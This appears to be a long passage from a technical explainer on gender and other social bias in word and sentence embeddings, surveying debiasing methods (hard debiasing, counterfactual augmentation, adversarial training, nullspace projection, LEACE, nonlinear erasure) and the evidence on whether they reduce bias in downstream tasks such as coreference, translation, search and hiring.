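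The researchers tested GN-GloVe on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" is the CEO, which fits the stereotype. A second set of sentences swaps the pronoun. These are F1 scores:

| Vectors | Fits stereotype | Goes against it | Gap | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 | 66.5 |
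| Hard-debiased GloVe | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 | 66.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 | 66.2 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender number | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 | 65.9 |

Both methods roughly halved the gap with little loss on ordinary text, although GN-GloVe did so only when the researchers left out the number that encodes gender. The remaining gap probably comes partly from the coreference program's training text, which debiasing the vectors doesn't change.

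GN-GloVe was better than hard-debiased or plain GloVe at telling real gender pairs from stereotypes on a test called SemBias. The task is to choose which of four word pairs is most like he–she: one gendered by definition (waiter–waitress), one stereotyped (doctor–nurse) and two unrelated. GN-GloVe chose the definitional pair 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for hard-debiased GloVe and 80.2% for plain GloVe. On questions about the two definitional pairs left out of GN-GloVe's training, it scored 75% and hard-debiased GloVe scored 25%, but two pairs are weak evidence about new words.

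GN-GloVe's other drawback is that it has to learn from the original text. An owner who only has finished vectors can't use it.

### Removing stereotypes but keeping gender

Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, remove gender bias from word vectors that have already been trained. They argue that "beard" should stay close to male words and "bikini" to female ones, while "doctor" and "nurse" should not be closer to either gender. Their method uses lists of 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words, 1,031 neutral words and 166 stereotyped professions.

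An encoder network turns each vector into a new one, and a decoder network is trained to rebuild the original from it. Two small networks score how feminine and how masculine the new vector is. The training loss is a weighted sum of four penalties: for feminine words that don't score as feminine, for masculine words that don't score as masculine, for neutral or stereotyped words with a component along the gender direction, and for errors in rebuilding the original. The last penalty has a weight of 1 and the others 0.0001 each.

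The gains were small. On SemBias, the method reduced GloVe's rate of stereotyped choices from 10.9% to 8.0%, but an encoder and decoder trained without debiasing penalties reached 8.2%, so most of the reduction came from re-encoding the vectors rather than from the four lists. For GN-GloVe, the method reduced the rate from 1.4% to 1.1%.

Kaneko and Bollegala also report that their method beats hard debiasing, which they say chose stereotyped pairs 9.5% of the time and unrelated pairs 6.4%. Zhao and colleagues report 6.4% for stereotyped pairs and 9.5% for unrelated pairs. If Zhao and colleagues are correct, hard debiasing chose fewer stereotyped pairs than the newer method did on the same GloVe vectors.

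### Swapping words in the training text

Anyone who controls the training text can change it before training the embeddings. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of the text with gendered words swapped. In the copy, "The woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "The man cleaned the kitchen", so "kitchen" appears equally often with "woman" and "man".

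The program that swaps gendered words uses part-of-speech labels to determine whether "her" becomes "him" or "his". It doesn't swap words that refer to a named person, because that would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth".

Lu and colleagues measured bias in a coreference program by how much its score for linking a pronoun to an occupation changed when "he" became "she". Training with swapped gendered words reduced this bias by 66%, hard debiasing by 32% and the two together by 83%, with accuracy almost unchanged. The comparison favours swapping because the measure uses the same kind of swap as the training. The results still suggest that the methods work on different sources of bias, with hard debiasing acting on the pre-trained vectors and swapping on the program's own training text.

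The exception for named people can reinforce bias. If a text says "Tom… He is a successful and powerful executive", the copy keeps "he", so the link between "he" and "executive" appears twice. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swap names too. They matched 2,500 male with 2,500 female first names from US records, pairing names that were about equally common and equally specific to one gender. Pairing "James" with the rare "Sybil" would only make "Sybil" behave like a man's name.

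They also replaced duplication with substitution, in which each document has a 50% chance of a swap and appears only once. This halves the text to process and avoids odd statistics, such as nearly every word occurring an even number of times. Substitution may also leak less training data, since a language model trained on duplicated swaps leaked more in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier.

On the Gigaword vectors, the WEAT effect linking maths to men and art to women was 1.32 before treatment. Substitution with names brought it to −0.19, and hard debiasing reversed the association, with an effect of −0.73. The same methods left most of the association in the Wikipedia vectors, where each reduced the effect only from 1.64 to 1.05.

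Swapping also produces false or odd sentences, such as "he has hot flashes because of menopause", an example from *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024). In hospital notes such errors could mislead a medical model, so an owner would have to exclude many sentences. The word lists used for swapping have gaps too. Pairing "manager" with "manageress" implies that a manager is a man, "breastfeed" has no counterpart, and pairs leave out people who are neither men nor women. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) describes a move from dictionaries towards models that write the counterfactual sentences.

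### Race and religion

Gender debiasing usually treats gender as binary, an approach that doesn't work for race or religion. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended hard and soft debiasing to more than two groups. They trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences from US Reddit users, and the resulting vectors linked "black" to "homeless" and "muslim" to "uneducated".

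The extension to more than two groups puts one word per group into each defining set, subtracts the set's average from each word's vector and runs the same principal component analysis. With three groups, the three resulting vectors add up to zero, so they lie in a plane, and eliminating them completely can require removing two directions instead of one. Neutralising and equalising then work as before.

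To measure the result, the researchers took words for the groups, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and words that should have nothing to do with them, such as "violent". They averaged the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a score of 1 means no association on average:

| Bias | Before | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
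| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All the scores moved towards 1, but the measure averages over the groups, so it can't show whether "violent" is still closer to "mosque" than to "church". Most people would mean that kind of difference by religious bias. The researchers also say that their word lists come from US studies and may not suit other countries.

Bolukbasi and colleagues leave open how the method would work in languages where most nouns have a grammatical gender. In French, for instance, a direction built from word pairs might capture grammar as well as stereotypes. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, argues that research on gender bias has to go beyond English because forms of gender oppression vary between cultures.

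### Contextual and sentence embeddings

Contextual models such as BERT have no fixed table of vectors to correct, but researchers have adapted older bias measures to them. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) feeds each WEAT word into BERT alone, computes the effect size at every layer and averages the results. This is convenient but ignores context, which these models are designed to use. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) puts the words into short sentences, such as "she likes" followed by a school subject, and compares probabilities.

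Some methods for debiasing word embeddings have been adapted to language models. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) compared five debiasing methods. SentenceDebias extends hard debiasing by placing gendered words in sentences, estimating a bias direction from the sentences' vectors and removing it by projection. A second method repeats such projections several times. The survey's version of word swapping trains a finished model further on Wikipedia sentences with words swapped, and a fourth method does further training with more dropout. The fifth, Self-Debias, acts only while a model generates text and leaves its vectors unchanged, so it can't help a classifier that uses them.

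The original form of hard debiasing now matters mainly for older software and as the basis for these projection methods. Researchers still use WEAT widely in computational social science, according to *ML-EAT*. Newer work, such as *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, also tries to change stereotypes inside the language model.

Hard debiasing can remove accurate information when it is adapted to sentences, and a larger word list cannot solve this problem. The fixed vector for "pilot" should not lean male or female, so removing its gender component does little harm. But a sentence embedding of Edith Parnell's note also encodes the fact that this pilot is a woman. Subtracting a gender direction weakens both the stereotype and that fact, so a doctor who searches the hospital's notes for female patients may no longer find hers.

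## Does debiasing remove the bias or only hide it?

After hard debiasing, "nurse" is exactly as similar to "he" as to "she", so any test that compares it with those two words shows no bias. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for the stereotype in the rest of the vector. They tested hard-debiased word2vec vectors and GN-GloVe, which keeps gender in one reserved dimension, and concluded that both methods mostly hide the bias.

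### What a program can still recover

Gonen and Goldberg measured each word's original bias as its vector's component along the difference between the "he" and "she" vectors before debiasing. They left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", and took the 500 remaining words that leaned most towards men and the 500 that leaned most towards women. A clustering program then sorted the debiased vectors of these words into two groups by how close together they lay, without any gender labels. Random groups would match the words' original leanings about half the time.

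They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words to predict a word's original leaning from its debiased vector, and tested it on the other 4,000. Finally, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and measured how closely that count correlated with the word's own original bias.

| Test | word2vec | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
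|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original bias | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between bias and neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The clustering result somewhat overstates the remaining stereotype. The most biased words included "breastfeeding" and "bra" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other. Any useful embedding would separate words about childcare from words about sport, even if it contained no trace of gender. The figures for occupations are stronger evidence, because occupation words were the main target of debiasing. Hard debiasing weakened the link between an occupation's original bias and the bias of its neighbours, but most of the link remained, and GN-GloVe hardly changed it.

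### Why stereotyped words stay together

Removing the gender direction changes a word's similarity to "she" a great deal and its similarity to most other words very little. Take two words whose vectors have length 1, with gender components a and b and similarity s. After neutralising, their similarity is

(s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a component of 0.3 on the female side of the gender direction, and their similarity is 0.6. "Captain" has a component of 0.3 on the male side, and its similarity to "nurse" is 0.2. Neutralising all three words lowers the first similarity to 0.56 and raises the second to 0.32. "Nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist" because the two words appear in similar contexts, which also affects the other 299 dimensions of their vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this indirect bias in words like "softball",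 but their method removes only the part along the gender direction.

Gonen and Goldberg argue that these neighbours are the real danger, and describe analogies about "he" and "she" as "party tricks". A program that learns from past hiring decisions to mark down "receptionist" will probably mark down similar words too, without using a pronoun. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, cite a real case of this kind, in which Amazon trained a recruitment model on records from a male-dominated workforce and it penalised résumés containing terms associated with women. Amazon later abandoned the model.

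### Going after the neighbours

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction and that hard debiasing therefore removes the wrong component. To test this, they doubled the number of sentences containing "boy" in a training text and retrained GloVe. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, and the one between "man" and "woman" by 1.8%.

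Their method therefore removes one extra direction before hard debiasing. To choose it, the program tests each of the main directions along which the vectors vary by removing it, applying hard debiasing and clustering the most biased words. It then selects the direction whose removal makes the clusters match gender least. Among the 1,000 most biased words, the clusters matched gender for 100% of the words with the original GloVe vectors, 68.1% after hard debiasing and 59.5% after the new method.

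This is weak evidence, because the program used the same kind of score to choose the direction. A coreference test is more convincing. On one type of sentence, the gap in F1 between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it fell from 29.0 points to 19.7 with hard debiasing and to 7.7 with the new method. But the new method reduced the association of men's names with careers and women's names with family barely more than hard debiasing did. The WEAT effect size was 1.81 for GloVe, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after the new method. Vectors can therefore look almost unbiased on one measure and strongly biased on another.

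### Predicting occupations from biographies

Another reply to Gonen and Goldberg is that the gender clusters left after debiasing do no harm unless they change what a system decides. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested this by training classifiers to predict occupations from biographies in *Bias in Bios* (2019), a collection of 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations. Bolukbasi was also the first author of the paper that introduced hard debiasing.

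For each occupation, the researchers compared how often the classifier recognised women and men who really had that job:

gap = | Pr(correct | woman in the job) − Pr(correct | man in the job) |

If the occupation classifier recognises 70% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.10. The researchers averaged the gap over all 28 occupations. They also trained a second classifier to predict gender from the first one's internal summary of each biography.

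| Treatment | Occupation correct | Average gap | Gender predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GloVe) | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Hard debiasing of every word | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Ordinary hard debiasing made the classifier less fair. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components are mostly noise that masks the signal from "he" and "she". Hard debiasing sets these components to zero but keeps the gendered words, so the classifier can detect the person's gender more easily.

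Treating every word as neutral avoids this, because "he" and "she" then get the same vector. Both steps are necessary, since neutralising alone left a gap of 0.103, larger than with no treatment, and equalising alone left a gap of 0.080. The paper gives no error ranges, so the small difference between strong debiasing and deleting gendered words means little, but strong debiasing preserved more accuracy.

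### Translating "my friend"

Unlike an occupation classifier, a translation model needs to distinguish "he" from "she". Spanish requires a choice between "amigo" and "amiga" for "friend", and the right choice often depends on a pronoun or name earlier in the sentence.

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, trained English-Spanish systems on 16.6 million sentence pairs. They tested them on about 1,000 sentences such as "I've known Mary for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk." Each system has an encoder, which processes the English, and a decoder, which produces the Spanish, and the researchers could start either or both from ready-made word vectors. These are the shares of sentences in which "friend" correctly became "amiga":

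| Starting vectors | Sentences with "her" | Sentences with "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 69.5% |
| GloVe in both parts | 100% | 90.0% |
| GloVe in the encoder only | 2.6% | 0% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe in both parts | 99.9% | 100% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe in the decoder only | 12.0% | 0% |
| GN-GloVe in both parts | 99.6% | 56.4% |

With "him" or "John", every system chose "amigo" almost every time. Hard debiasing in both parts gave the best result, and general translation quality stayed close to that of the system without ready-made vectors. But where the vectors were placed had a far larger effect than debiasing did, so it is hard to credit debiasing with the improvement. Translating "friend" with the right gender also didn't guarantee the right gender for the job. For a female refrigeration mechanic, the same system wrote "mi amiga trabaja como mecánico", which uses the feminine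 word for "friend" but the masculine word for "mechanic".

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) debiased the embeddings of trained translation systems from English into German, Hebrew and Russian. The test sentences went against gender stereotypes, such as by describing a female doctor. On average, the systems got the gender right 48.1% of the time before debiasing. Hard debiasing raised this to 49.6% at best, and LEACE, a newer method with a mathematical proof, raised it to 53.8%. LEACE helped when applied to the decoder's embeddings but lowered the figure to 43.4% when applied to the encoder's.

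The effect also depended on the language, with the best settings raising accuracy from 57.7% to 61.9% in German but only from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian. The researchers suggest that this is because the methods work badly on job titles that the systems store as several word pieces. Only 59% of the titles were a single piece in the Russian system, compared with 83% in the German one. When people checked one hard-debiased system, 184 of the 1,584 translations had changed, and about a third of those changes corrected the gender of the job.

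Debiasing English vectors also does not remove the bias in another language's vectors. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) aligned hard-debiased English vectors with Spanish ones and found that masculine Spanish job titles were still closer to their English equivalents than feminine titles were.

Current systems do the same. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque and found that models overused the masculine most consistently for "housekeeper", although 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque labour market are women. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several models mostly translated in the feminine.

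### Do embedding scores predict unfair decisions?

Researchers often debias embeddings and report a lower WEAT score, assuming that systems built on the embeddings will then be fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings, then made each set more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. For every version, they measured the WEAT score and the bias of a system that used the embeddings for coreference in English or for hate speech detection in English or Spanish.

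WEAT and application bias rose and fell together only in coreference with word2vec, where the correlation was moderate. In Spanish hate speech detection, no condition showed a positive correlation overall. In English, changing the vectors after training gave a positive correlation for recall, while changing the training text gave a negative one. Before any changes, hate speech detectors built on fastText were 10 points more precise for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women, while those built on word2vec were 4 points less precise for abuse aimed at men.

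The study didn't test hard debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg had found that this method leaves a word's neighbours in place, so the researchers expected it to change WEAT scores without changing bias in the application. They also tested only two kinds of task, and later work has narrowed their conclusion. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests. It found a moderate to high correlation for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 left a coreference gap of about 0.1 in F1.

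In contextual models, too, embedding scores do not reliably predict bias in an application. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that some embedding measures tracked bias on the biographies task strongly and others much less. In an earlier test, an embedding measure had correlated strongly with application bias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated that test but computed the measure on a different dataset, and the correlation vanished (r² = 0.025). An embedding score can therefore help predict bias in an application if it uses the same words and the same kind of bias. But if an engineer has to build the application's own test to find those words, the score adds little.

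Bias scores for whole language models can also improve when a model gets worse at language. Two common benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, check whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped version. A model too damaged to tell good sentences from bad ones would choose each about half the time and appear unbiased. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports this problem in the 2021 comparison of five debiasing methods. Some methods that improved the bias scores also changed how well the model handled language, so it was unclear what a lower score meant.

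### Bias in search and recruitment embeddings

Search engines now often use embeddings of whole passages. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) tested nine models, including OpenAI's ada-002, and all of them associated some professions with gendered terms. The strength of the association varied widely with the model and the exact words.

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied how such associations affect search results. They used 118 queries and documents in male, female and neutral versions that were otherwise identical. Earlier work had found that search models often score the male version higher. If the hospital's search engine did this, a doctor who typed "pilot with double vision" might find Edith Parnell's note ranked below an otherwise identical one about a man.

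In the five small models examined, the difference began in the input embeddings and reached the final score through a few attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. Disabling those heads reduced the difference, except for the documents where it was largest. In those cases, the query often contained the neutral word, as in "when is a partner too tall?" The same heads also match words in the query with words in the document, so disabling them could make the search worse.

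The researchers then tried adding a fixed vector to the model's internal representations. At the input embeddings, this shrank the difference between male and female documents whichever direction they pushed in, which may mean it only added noise. In the late attention heads, it moved the scores towards female or male documents as intended. They tested this on only 100 documents and warn that the added vector may also disrupt how the model matches words.

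Debiasing the embeddings can't remove bias that comes from the documents. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) tested chatbots that look up documents before answering. All three search methods increased gender bias on an English question set, including BM25, which matches words without embeddings. On a Chinese set, stereotyped documents raised the bias score sharply and counter-stereotyped ones lowered it below zero.

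Deleting gendered words from job applications also leaves gender detectable. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic applications, half from men and half from women. A classifier given the embedded biography and the applicant's qualifications predicted gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, its accuracy was still 74.5% to 80.2%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large leaked the most, but GloVe, a decade older, leaked nearly as much (75.7%). Training the scoring model against a simulated attacker improved fairness mainly when the gendered words were still in the text, so Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys recommend it as an addition to deleting them.

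Whether the leaked information changes a ranking also depends on the training data. *ConFit v2* (2025) matches real résumés to jobs by their embeddings. Restoring gender information to the training résumés, 72% of which came from men, widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%.

Stereotypes in the embeddings may not predict which group a system will favour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often 13 language models accepted male and female candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often, but ten of the other twelve favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Reducing a supposed preference for men in those ten models could widen the gap.

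### Naming the harm

Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "bias". Bolukbasi and colleagues call a neutral word biased if its vector leans along the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg call it biased if its original leaning can still be recovered from its neighbours. Prost and colleagues define bias as a gap in a classifier's errors between genders. Hard debiasing succeeded on the first definition but failed on the other two.

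In 2020 Blodgett and others surveyed research on bias in language technology and criticised the field for leaving its definitions of bias unstated. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues quote their description of the work as "rife with unstated assumptions" and report that a third of the surveyed papers concerned word embeddings. Blodgett and others argue that researchers should say which behaviour is harmful, how, and to whom before measuring anything. Some harms are representational, as when a translation system turns every doctor into a man. Others are allocational, as when a group loses something material, such as jobs or money. The choice of word lists also matters, and Sousa and Kern repeat a warning that developers of hand-made debiasing methods may build in their own biases.

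The harm also determines which errors to count. A hate speech detector that wrongly flags harmless posts in a dialect censors its speakers, so the tester should compare false alarms across dialects. If the detector misses abuse aimed at migrants, the tester should compare misses across the groups targeted.

In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) directly measured one harm, the extra work of correcting gender in machine translation. They had 88 people, mostly professional translators and some high-school students, correct Google Translate's output so that it referred to a woman or to a man. Each person made both kinds of correction, but never on the same sentence. On average, 221 of 250 sentences needed changes to refer to a woman, and 64 needed changes to refer to a man. The feminine corrections took 2 hours 27 minutes and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes.

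They also estimated the cost of correcting the Italian translations of 5,629 words of English text. A translator who charges by the amount of editing would charge €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine one. A translator who charges by the English word would earn the same for both and do the extra work unpaid. The €25 difference depends on an assumed price increase at 10 edits per 100 words, which the feminine version only just reached with 10.9. The difference in time doesn't depend on prices. The usual automatic bias scores correlated only weakly with the extra time and editing (about −0.2). The test covered one translation system, and it used only sentences that refer to people, so ordinary documents would show a smaller gap.

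A hospital that ranks job applicants with embeddings could build a similar test for the harm of leaving qualified women off the shortlist. Suppose 200 men and 200 women among past applicants were qualified, and the program shortlists 150 of the men and 120 of the women. Its recall is 75% for men and 60% for women. The hospital can debias the embeddings, rerun the same applications, and check whether the 15-point gap shrinks and how many qualified people the program now shortlists in total.

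The hard part is deciding who was qualified. If past managers underrated women, their records will leave out some women the program should have found. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys could check their models against unbiased scores only because the applications were synthetic. A hospital would have to ask new assessors to judge a sample of real applications without seeing names or other signs of gender.

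## Can an attribute such as gender be erased so that nobody can infer it?

A program that ranks job applicants by their embeddings can't ignore gender as easily as a person reading applications with the names removed. The vectors contain many small traces of gender, which Gonen and Goldberg's classifier could still detect after hard debiasing. Such traces also threaten privacy, because someone who stole the vectors could infer each applicant's gender, age or ethnicity without recovering any of the text. Making gender impossible to predict from the vectors would prevent the program from using it and a thief from inferring it.

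Whether an attribute can be erased depends on the kind of predictor used to infer it. Researchers say that vectors guard an attribute against a class of predictors if no predictor in that class does better than one that makes the same guess for everyone. The simplest class is linear predictors, which multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. Neural networks can combine the numbers in far more complicated ways, so guarding against them is much harder.

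### Training against an adversary

An owner who trains the embedding model can teach it to drop the attribute. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, did this with a model that predicts the star ratings of online reviews. An encoder turns each review into a vector, and a classifier predicts the rating from it. An adversary, which is another small network, tries to predict the reviewer's gender, age or country from the same vector. The encoder and the classifier minimise

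error on the rating − λ × adversary's error

while the adversary minimises its own error. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the attribute. At each training step, the adversary's error indicates how the vector would have to change to make the attribute easier to predict, and the encoder changes it in the opposite direction.

Using adversaries for all three attributes seemed to have no downside, since the rating score stayed the same. The adversary's accuracy on the reviewer's country fell from 53.4% to 28.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy on gender fell from 66.9% to 62.5%, almost the 62.3% that comes from always guessing the more common gender.

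But the researchers measured privacy with the same adversaries that had trained alongside the encoder. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg trained a new attacker on the finished vectors. Their data were tweets with balanced labels, so guessing gives 50%, and they used African-American and Standard American English as a proxy for race. When the encoder had trained to predict a tweet's sentiment, the adversary's accuracy on race was 49.0%. A new attacker with exactly the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On tweets that the encoder had never seen, it reached 59.7%. The leak was similar or worse in the other settings, where the encoder learned to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user:

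| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's failure was misleading because the encoder had to defeat only that one network, with the weights it had at that moment. The encoder can move the information into a form that those weights don't detect, and by the time the adversary adjusts, the encoder has changed again. An attacker trained afterward works with vectors that no longer change. This explanation is likely, though Elazar and Goldberg did not prove it. They did rule out the possibility that the encoder had removed the information only from the tweets it trained on, because new attackers also succeeded on those tweets. They also found that the tweets whose authors'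 race stayed predictable contained rarer words, which the encoder had had little chance to learn to hide.

Making the adversary larger, giving it more weight and using several at once helped in some settings. Five adversaries together lowered the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries the model could no longer learn sentiment. Sousa and Kern likewise conclude from their review that adversarial learning reduces leakage but does not remove protected attributes completely.

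In *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018) train a model, freeze it, and only then train an attacker on its vectors. With no defence, the attacker identified the gender of blog authors 63.9% of the time from vectors made for sorting posts by topic. A model trained directly to predict gender reached 65.7%, so the topic vectors had kept nearly all of the usable information about gender. One of their defences uses an adversary that tries to rebuild the text itself, which removes the need to list the attributes to hide. They report a better balance of accuracy and privacy, but warn that one attacker's failure is not enough to show that a vector is safe.

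### Removing one direction after another

Adversarial training requires control of the embedding model. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues' method, iterative nullspace projection, changes finished vectors instead, as hard debiasing does. Hard debiasing removes a direction that people chose by listing pairs such as "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find the directions:

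1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. It gives each vector x the score w · x, where w is its list of weights.
2. Remove from every vector its component along w, which makes the score 0 for all of them. The vectors with a score of 0 form the classifier's nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors. It has to find another direction that still predicts the attribute.
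4. Remove that direction too, and repeat until no new classifier beats guessing.

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). The score of x is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Since w has length 1, step 2 subtracts 2w = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

The researchers applied this to GloVe vectors, using the words that leaned most towards men and towards women. At first, a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After ten rounds its accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs. People evidently can't think of all the ways in which word vectors encode gender.

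After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance, but a neural network with one hidden layer still identified a word's gender leaning 85.0% of the time. Stereotyped neighbours also remained, and the correlation between an occupation's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Thirty-five rounds may also be more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reports that one well-chosen projection protected vectors about as well against linear classifiers and disturbed the neighbours of unrelated words less.

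### When every linear predictor fails

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean vector.

The reason is that a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's mean vector. If women and men have the same mean vector, any linear predictor gives both groups the same average score. Individual scores can still vary, but the theorem covers convex losses, for which giving everyone the average score does at least as well as spreading scores around it. Conversely, if the two means differ, a score that rises slightly from one mean towards the other beats the constant guess.

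LEACE, which did best in the translation tests described earlier, makes the means equal while moving the vectors as little as possible. For an attribute with two values, let Δ be the difference between the two mean vectors, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The formula then comes down to

x′ = x − Δ × [Δ · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [Δ · Σ⁻¹Δ]

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the overall mean is (0, 0), and women and men differ on average only in the first number. Across the dataset, the first number tends to rise by 1 when the second rises by 1. Hard removal turns (4, 1) into (0, 1). LEACE turns it into (1, 1), because it replaces the first number with the best linear estimate from the second. That estimate contains nothing about gender that a linear predictor can use, and the vector stays closer to the original than it does after hard removal.

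A curved boundary can separate two groups even when their means are equal. If two women are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and two men are at (0, 3) and (0, −3), the mean of each group is (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. But a circle of radius 2 around the origin separates the women from the men, so an attacker can identify everyone's gender by measuring each point's distance from the origin.

A straight line can also predict gender better than chance here. One man is above the line y = 2 and the other three people are below it, so labelling everyone above it a man and everyone below it a woman is right three times out of four. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the loss, because the loss also depends on how confident a predictor is. A score that rises with y gives one man a better score and the other a worse one, and the gain never exceeds the penalty. An auditor who counts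 correct answers may therefore find a little leakage even in perfectly treated data.

On BERT embeddings of the online biographies described earlier, LEACE reduced a measure of the gap in recall between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy at predicting occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the occupation classifier on the treated vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158. An owner who publishes the treated vectors can't stop recipients from retraining.

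### Non-linear erasure

Two methods from 2026 try to protect vectors against all predictors. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, first tested existing methods, including some designed for non-linear attackers. Even with the best of these, an attacker could predict the attribute 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than by always guessing the most common group.

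Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a statistic called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. A program estimates it by checking, for every pair of texts, how similar their vectors are and whether their writers share the attribute. The statistic is above zero if writers with similar vectors share the attribute more often than other pairs do. With a suitable measure of similarity and unlimited data, it is zero only if vector and attribute are independent, so it also detects curved patterns like the circle. After erasure, the accuracy of several kinds of non-linear attacker fell to roughly the guessing rate on all the datasets tested.

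Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, add a guarantee. One network compresses the original vector into a new one, and another rebuilds the original from the new vector plus the person's gender. Since the second network receives the gender separately, the new vector doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty based on the same statistic discourages it from doing so. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the new vector is fully independent of gender, the new vector contains everything in the original except gender. On the biographies, the method kept more accuracy on occupation than Obliviator for the same amount of leakage, even though it used no occupation labels.

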